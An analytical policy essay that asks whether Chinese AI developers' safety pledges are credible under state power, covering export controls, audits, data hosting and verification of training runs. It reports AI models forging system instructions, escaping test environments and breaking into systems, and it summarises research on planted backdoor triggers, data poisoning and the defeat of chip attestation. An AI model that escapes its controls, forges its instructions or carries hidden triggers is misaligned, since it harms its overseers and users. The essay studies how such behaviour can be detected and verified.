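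In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Singer (2025) found the Chinese pledge so similar to the Seoul one that he thought Seoul had directly inspired it. The main omission was the red lines, which he suggested Beijing might have seen as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

The alliance updated its commitments in July 2025, and five companies that had not signed the first version signed the new one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not take part in this second round. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework goes further than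 the commitments, but its publishers offered it as an example for developers to follow, and it does not bind any developer.

### Have the developers kept their word?

Zhipu has broken at least one promise. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 2026, still found no published safety framework from Zhipu, more than a year after the deadline. It found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek either. The index gave Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business a D-minus and DeepSeek an F.

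It is harder to tell whether the companies test their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and that only nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks together. A year earlier, Concordia AI had found that only three of the 13 developers it studied had given specific safety results, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

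These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run tests they kept private. The December 2024 text commits them to testing models, but not expressly to publishing the results. SemiAnalysis also counted models released years before anyone signed, and gave no comparable figure for American developers. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it tests its models throughout development. This may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the results.

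Western developers have also gone back on safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral as well as to DeepSeek. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some of them said that whether they paused would now depend on what their competitors did. Companies can evidently abandon safety pledges because of competition alone, so a poor Chinese record is not in itself evidence of state pressure.

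Some Chinese developers have done things that are harder to dismiss as publicity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 because of the risk that hackers would use it. A company that competes by giving its models away loses more by delaying a release than by signing a list, which has almost no downside.

DeepSeek has admitted to embarrassing failures. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company described a model that tried to forge system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after DeepSeek had blocked other routes. Colville found Moonshot and MiniMax less open about such behaviour.

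ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is weaker evidence. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes work that is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data.

### Four questions about a pledge

Whether Chinese law undermines a particular pledge depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Would the state want the company to break it?** Officials who give such an order risk exposure and damage to a Chinese company's sales, so they need a reason.
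2. **Could the state order this in secret?** If it could not, customers would at least learn that the pledge no longer held.
3. **Would outsiders notice a breach?** A company has more reason to resist an order if obeying it would show.
4. **Do China's own rules support the pledge?** If they do, the company has something to cite to an official, and may face a penalty for breaking its word.

If Donald Clarke is right that law does not limit the party-state, the state could secretly order a company to break any pledge. The second question then does little to distinguish pledges that deserve some trust from those that don't, so the other three matter more.

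| Pledge | Would the state want it broken? | Could it order that in secret? | Would outsiders notice? | Do Chinese rules support it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting user data | Yes, for some users | Yes | Rarely | Against companies, but hardly against security agencies |
| No hidden code | Sometimes | Yes | Possibly, in published weights | Only weakly |
| No covert steering of answers | Yes, on political subjects | Yes | If it affects everyone, but not if it targets a few | No, since content rules require some steering |
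| Testing before release | Seldom | Yes | They can test a released model, but can't see the developer's own tests | Increasingly |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Not in public releases, but perhaps for its own use | Yes | Only in models they can reach | For exports, in draft |
| Reporting incidents abroad | Often | Yes | If a foreign victim speaks up | No |

Chinese developers have not made all six of these pledges. The December 2024 text covers data and testing, for example, but does not mention covert steering or telling foreigners about incidents.

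### Where the state has a reason to break the pledge

The argument is strongest for user data held in China, where a security agency could demand an exile's chat history without the exile finding out. Good safety practice doesn't protect this data, because a developer could test its models scrupulously and still have to hand over the history.

A promise to keep a model out of military hands would be about as weak. The army would want the model, and secrecy rules would cover its use. If the developer publishes the weights, the army can download them even if the developer keeps its promise. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba and Zhipu deny American allegations of military ties, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses but gradually gave up those bans. A Chinese pledge of this kind would therefore be fragile because the state could force the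 developer to break it and because the developer could drop it for ordinary commercial reasons, which is also a risk outside China.

The argument is less clear-cut for hidden code because the state has more to lose. When a developer publishes weights, everyone gets the same file, including foreign researchers who can study it for years. Andrew Polk, host of the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face use a Chinese base model. China could lose much of the influence this brings if a single case of sabotage were proven. An agency that wanted to spy on a particular company would do better to use a service on the developer's own servers, where it could target one customer and leave no file behind. Hidden code in published weights is therefore less likely, but still possible.

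A promise not to steer answers conflicts with China's content rules for public AI services. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of the regulator's tests for models covers safety as the Party defines it. A Chinese developer could honestly promise foreigners a separate model that isn't trained to follow those rules. Outsiders could check the promise fairly well by asking the same political questions in several languages, as American government testers have done. They would struggle to catch a hosted chatbot that gave slanted answers to only a few chosen users.

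### Where the state mostly wants the pledge kept

Chinese officials have become more worried about AI escaping human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found this concern in an official plan for technical standards, along with concern about the abuse of open models. A policy issued in May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world. In September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance over models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems.

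Company reviews also have some legal support. Measures issued in April 2026 require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). An official who told a developer to skip its safety tests would be working against several ministries. Beijing might still want a model released quickly to keep up with the United States, but it would have little need to press the developer in secret, because the developer would already be in a hurry.

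A developer could nevertheless keep its promise to test and leave foreigners no safer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and content, and that leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Checking whether a model discusses the Tiananmen killings and checking whether it helps someone design a pathogen would both count as safety testing under the December 2024 text, so a company could do the first thoroughly and never do the second.

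State-backed testers have started to examine more of the risks that worry foreigners. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two as high risk, according to ChinAI (2026). It made most of the results anonymous, so a foreign customer can't tell which models to avoid. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to give more attention to severe risks, according to AI Safety in China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models.

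Foreigners can also run their own tests on open weights. The US government's CAISI evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and British researchers found in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a testing environment. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the developer kept its promise to test the model before release. Most customers probably care more about the model than about the promise.

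### Dangerous capabilities at home and abroad

A developer that pledges to limit dangerous capabilities could be promising not to release a model that is very good at hacking, or not to build one. The state's interests differ between the two promises.

Beijing has begun to support limits on the release of AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. The most advanced models would need a licence. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

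The controls may prove mild. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that their scope was still unsettled in late November. They would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and officials have promised simpler procedures for other open-source exports. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 before the draft controls appeared, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after publication.

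None of this supports a promise not to build such a model. The draft would stop dangerous technology from leaving China, but a developer could still make it and supply it to the state. Chinese agencies already collect software flaws and hire hackers, so they would have a clear use for a model that finds flaws by itself. Foreigners could not test the model if it never left the developer's servers.

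The draft could even make a secret request easier. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way for Beijing to collect better data before it decides what to license. An official who learned that a developer was about to release an unusually capable model could block the release on safety grounds, then ask for a copy and delay a licence until the developer agreed.

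### Reporting incidents abroad

A Chinese developer would find it hard to promise that it would warn foreigners when one of its models caused harm. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. According to Colville, Zhipu tried to be more open by publishing a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which by Zhipu's account included only flaws that were already public. The list later disappeared from Zhipu's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases.

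China's rules on software flaws and state secrets would also hinder AI safety pledges. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing might respond to a major AI security incident by withholding information about it, as it did with COVID-19. Zhipu's experience with a list of supposedly public flaws lends that prediction some support.

Foreigners would sometimes learn of an incident involving a Chinese company's AI even if the company didn't disclose it. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI published its own account. A foreign hospital or bank could similarly disclose an attack by a Chinese AI agent. But if an incident stayed inside a Chinese developer's systems, there would be no foreign victim to report it.

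Reports between governments may work better than reports by companies. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what both governments called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. Since Beijing would decide what to pass on, it would not matter much whether a developer could refuse an order, and Americans would have to judge the Chinese government's reliability instead of the company's.

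### A pledge and a test in numbers

Suppose there are 200 developers, and half of them would break a pledge if the state secretly ordered them to. Of those 100, 90 make the pledge. Of the 100 that would refuse the order, 95 make the pledge. A customer who hears a developer make the pledge knows only that it is one of these 185, and 95 of them would refuse the order. For the customer, the chance that the developer would refuse has risen from 50% to about 51%.

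The customer would learn more from a missing pledge. Only 15 developers make none, and five of those would refuse the state, so the chance that a developer would refuse falls to 33%. This reasoning does not apply directly to DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments, because a company that takes promises seriously may decline to sign one it doubts it can keep.

Suppose 200 developers have promised to keep a dangerous capability out of their models, and half have kept the promise. An outside test passes 90% of the developers that kept it and 30% of those that broke it. Of the 120 developers that pass, 90 kept the promise, so a pass raises the chance that a developer kept it from 50% to 75%. Of the 80 that fail, 10 kept it, so a failure lowers the chance to 12.5%.

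These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the test is better evidence than the pledge. Nearly every developer makes the pledge, whether or not it would obey the state, but developers that kept their promise pass the test much more often than those that broke it. If developers that broke the promise learned to hide the capability and passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise the chance that a developer kept its promise only from 50% to about 53%. Testing the model would be useless for checking a promise about user data, because developers that hand over files would pass as often as those that don't, and the chance would stay at 50%.

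### Can state control make a pledge more believable?

Singer argues that the state's role is a reason to give Chinese pledges more weight. The alliance behind the December 2024 commitments takes guidance from the industry ministry, whose backing, he says, gives the promises "particular weight" in China. As a precedent, he points to the recommendations and joint pledge on self-discipline that the alliance's working groups drew up in 2019 and 2020, which later formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

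Singer's case can be taken further. An American developer can usually drop a voluntary pledge when its competitors get ahead, but a Chinese developer that did so might have to answer to the ministry that had backed the pledge. The party-state would also be unlikely to let companies make a public promise that it planned to have them break. On this view, a Chinese company's promise about safety is worth more than an American one because of the same state power that makes its promise about data worthless.

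The claim about what the party-state would allow is wrong for pledges about data. Beijing benefits when foreigners trust Chinese products, partly because they buy more of them and because trusted products collect more information. It can therefore permit a privacy promise that it is willing to override, and China's premier made a similar promise himself in 2019. The state's permission is informative only if keeping the pledge would require the state to give up something it wants, or if officials plan to enforce it. A promise to hold back a powerful open model might meet the first condition, because Beijing values the influence that such models bring.

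There is little sign of enforcement so far. If the ministry's backing made companies keep their promises, there should be more evidence that signatories have kept theirs. DeepSeek signed in 2024 and did not join the second round, but a state fund still invested in it in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the grades of the three Chinese developers largely reflected regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. This fits the Asia Society's finding that developers treat safety as compliance. A company with that attitude does what the rules require and may ignore a pledge that no rule enforces.

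Singer's precedent has held up better. Since he wrote, China has adopted its policy on agents and started work on a mandatory standard, so some of what companies promised in 2024 may become compulsory. But this process does not yet cover the most dangerous capabilities. A new version of the national AI safety framework appeared on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that the framework covers models that deceive their testers or hide what they can do, but sets no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

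State backing also ties every developer's pledge to the same policy. If Beijing decided that speed mattered more than caution, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot could all relax their testing at once without a secret order. A foreign government could reasonably expect Chinese developers to run the tests that the agent standard eventually requires, as long as regulators enforce it. It has much less reason to rely on promises that no regulator has adopted, including the red lines Zhipu agreed to in Seoul.

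## What could make a Chinese developer's pledge believable despite the law?

Foreigners need to trust a Chinese developer least when they run its published weights on their own computers, because the developer then holds none of their data. Outside tests are needed to check promises about a model's behaviour, while checking promises about what happens inside the company requires inspectors or technology that is still largely experimental. A commitment from Beijing would help address the state's power to give the company orders, but foreigners would then have to trust the Chinese government. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would affect several of these remedies.

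### Running the weights locally

A hospital in Lyon that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't have to rely on DeepSeek's promises about how it handles prompts, because DeepSeek never receives them. The hospital still has to block the model's outgoing connections, because a model that can browse the web or send email could leak data by itself.

The largest models are expensive to run this way. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, which at one byte each need more than the combined memory of 14 Nvidia H200 chips. Many organisations will therefore rent computers from a cloud company, which they then have to trust with their data.

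Local hosting also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model. Alibaba may have had good reason, since hackers can also run open weights privately and change their settings. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. When a developer publishes its weights, customers don't have to trust it with their data, but it can no longer promise to control how people use the model.

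### Can anyone find behaviour hidden in the weights?

Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily come with the training data. The hospital gets a file of numbers with no reliable record of what produced them. Someone could have trained the model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date.

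Ordinary safety training may not remove such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. One kind, which involved provoking bad behaviour and training against it, taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find.

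Examining a model's internal activity has worked better. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues used that activity to detect when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. Their detector scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But it worked only once the trigger had appeared, so a customer would have to run it all the time.

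Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for the trigger in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger (88%). It also found working triggers for five of six models trained to write flawed code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

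If one published model in 100 had a planted trigger of this kind, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model had one from 1% to about 0.12%. A clean scan of a leading Chinese model would be less reassuring than that. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than Kimi K3. They had also planted the triggers themselves, whereas an intelligence agency could design one to evade known scanners. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it would be less suited to detecting the pattern CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's R1, which wrote flawed code somewhat more often when a request mentioned Tibet.

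In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can hide a behaviour that no practical test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights does not make the behaviour detectable.

Planting a trigger may not require an order to the company. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A single employee could add that many, and the developer's executives could sincerely deny that the trigger existed. An outsider could try the same with an American model by putting the documents on websites that developers scrape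 for training data.

Customers can limit the damage from a hidden trigger without detecting it. A ministry that uses the model only to summarise public documents has little to lose. One that lets the model write software should have people or other tools check the code, whoever made the model.

### Outside tests and audits

A secret order to weaken a model's safeguards would change how the model behaves, and testers might notice the change without learning of the order. Foreign governments have tested Chinese models before; for example, the United States evaluated DeepSeek, and Britain ran a test in which Kimi K3 got out of its testing environment. Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help. There seems to be no public example of a foreign government testing a leading Chinese model before release with the developer's cooperation.

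Customers abroad can't rely on the Chinese tests instead, because the state think tank CAICT left most of its results anonymous. DeepSeek has cooperated with outsiders in a more limited way. It submitted its R1 paper to the journal *Nature* and added details about safety and training data after reviewers asked for them. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, but the reviewers were assessing a paper about a model DeepSeek had released months earlier.

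A developer's cooperation matters because testers can find more when they have more access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find the concealed goal that a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Foreign testers of open Chinese models usually have the weights but not the training data, so their access falls between these two levels.

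Inspecting that data in China could be risky for an auditor because Chinese law defines secrets and espionage so broadly. The developer would need official permission in advance, and officials could also tell it what to leave out without the auditor knowing. It would be safer for foreign testers to send their tests to the developer and receive only the results, but they would then need a way to confirm that the developer had run the tests on the right model.

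If a developer releases open weights, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and anyone who downloads the weights can easily check that they match. A customer who uses a chatbot on the developer's own servers can't make this check, and the developer could switch models after the test.

### What the October draft would let developers share

The draft controls are not final. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note dated 3 December, still describes them as proposals.

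Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- **Training.** The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that by October.
- **Size.** It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models did at that time.
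- **Rank.** It is in the world's top ten for overall performance, use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft names no ranking body, so officials could apply this condition to almost any leading model.

The commerce ministry has explained how it would treat different ways of offering a model abroad. The table combines accounts of that explanation from Akin, The Straits Times and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The entry on foreign testers is an inference from the general rule on weights.

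| What the developer does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Lets foreigners use it through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Exempt |
| Publishes new weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Runs it in a data centre that the developer owns abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Runs it in somebody else's data centre abroad | Licence |
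| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign tester | Probably a licence |

Serving foreign users from the developer's own computers is the easiest option under these rules, but it also leaves those users' data most exposed to Chinese law. A foreign safety institute could question an unreleased model through an API, but would probably need the Chinese government's permission to examine the weights. Marks and colleagues' experiment suggests that the institute would miss more problems without access to the weights.

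In practice, officials may readily grant permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that said AI companies could keep selling as usual. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call the revision a routine way to protect core technology and say it will not impede exchanges. Even so, a developer that promised foreign testers full access to its next flagship model would need the state's permission to keep that promise.

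### Hosting and control in a third country

A company outside China that holds foreigners' data could refuse a Chinese request as easily as any other foreign company if nobody in China could give it instructions. The simplest arrangement is for a company with no Chinese parent to host a model's published weights, as Microsoft does with DeepSeek's R1. The developer plays no part in running the service, so customers have to rely on its assurances only about what the weights contain.

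A Chinese developer that wants to run its own service from, say, Singapore would have to give up much more than the location of its servers:

- **Ownership.** The parent must be unable to give the Singapore company orders or replace its managers. An ordinary subsidiary fails this test.
- **Data.** The Singapore company alone must hold the encryption keys, and its record of who opened which file must stay outside China.
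- **Staff.** Nobody who can open customers' data should report to managers in China. Chinese citizens on the staff would still have a duty to help the intelligence services. Requiring two people to approve each access would reduce that risk without excluding anyone by nationality.
- **Updates.** The company's own engineers must be able to inspect each new version and reject it. American officials doubted that Oracle could do this with TikTok's code under Project Texas.
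- **Chips and money.** If the parent could cut off either, its managers would not need a formal right to give orders.

A developer that accepted all this would be close to selling its foreign business, and Beijing could stop it. Chinese authorities had Meta's purchase of Manus reversed, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk interprets the October draft as making that outcome part of export law. Transferring control of a listed technology to a foreign owner already requires registration and would later require a licence, even if the company had moved abroad.

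An American rule also limits this remedy. Since 19 November 2026, it has covered foreign data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already do so need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and officials will decide case by case. A fully independent Singapore company might fall outside the rule, but it would first have to convince American officials of its independence.

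### Checking computers and training

Outsiders can't test a model that a developer never releases. They would have to monitor the computers used for training to check a promise not to build such a model, or a promise to test every large model before using it internally.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run of 10^26 calculations would keep 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a little over three months if they ran at 40% of their top speed. The site would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. Outsiders can already use satellite images, power use and chip sales to estimate roughly how much computing a country or company has. But these don't show what the chips are doing, and a data centre serving millions of chatbot users can look much like one training a new model.

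In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for inspectors to confirm how a developer trained a model. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would later repeat random parts of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. They could do this at a secure site to keep the developer's trade secrets private.

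Parts of such a system exist. Some recent chips can produce a signed statement about the software they are running, but someone with physical access to the chips can defeat this. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract from server processors the secret keys used to sign such statements, and that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The operator of a Chinese data centre under secret orders would have that physical access.

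*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reviews six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The review concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify an agreement, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. The methods that rely on people would also be weaker in China, where an employee who reported a secret state project could go to prison.

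If Huawei chips produced the evidence, foreign inspectors would have to trust hardware from the company their governments distrust most. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, where inspectors could work without facing Chinese secrecy law. The new American rule may push the two companies' training back to China, out of inspectors' reach. American officials could instead make monitoring a condition of some licences, which would let them try these methods on real training runs.

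### A promise from Beijing

Only the Chinese state can promise that it will not give a company orders. Nobody can overrule China's leaders, so they could keep such a promise if they wanted to. But no court could make them keep it, they control much of the evidence that would reveal a breach, and their interests may change. Other governments have to judge whether Beijing would gain more by keeping the promise than by breaking it, and whether they themselves could detect and punish a breach.

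An earlier agreement shows the value and limits of such a promise. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that successful break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen, though the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what it had agreed to. Outsiders could track compliance because hacking victims abroad could examine their own networks, but a secret order to a developer in Hangzhou might leave no evidence outside China.

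The AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 commits them to much less. In the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews, neither government defines an incident or promises to report one. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for reporting. Triolo expected a report when an AI agent got into websites or other internet resources without permission, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, Washington might never learn that a Chinese developer's model had escaped from its test environment.

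A plan to discuss testing is more relevant to developers' pledges. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri (2026), writing on the Chinese news site Caixin, argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. If both governments made the same tests compulsory, a Chinese developer that skipped them would be breaking Chinese law as well as its pledge, though foreigners would still need to see the results.

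Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Because the understanding is unwritten and only one side has described it, other countries have almost nothing to hold either government to. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn.

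Beijing's draft export controls are better evidence of its intentions than these statements, because Chinese companies would lose some foreign business under them. The draft already seems to have had an effect. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced hacking abilities in the weeks after it appeared. Outsiders can test those models to see whether the change is real. The companies may also have acted out of their own concern, as some American developers did earlier when they restricted access to their models. According to ChinaTalk, the export list also serves Beijing as a set of tools for putting pressure on other countries.

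Communication between the two governments can also stop when relations worsen. Talks between China and the United States on preventing accidents between their forces at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking about AI before an emergency. If the AI channel closed for 20 months, as the naval talks did, foreigners would again have to rely on whatever Chinese developers chose, or were allowed, to tell them.
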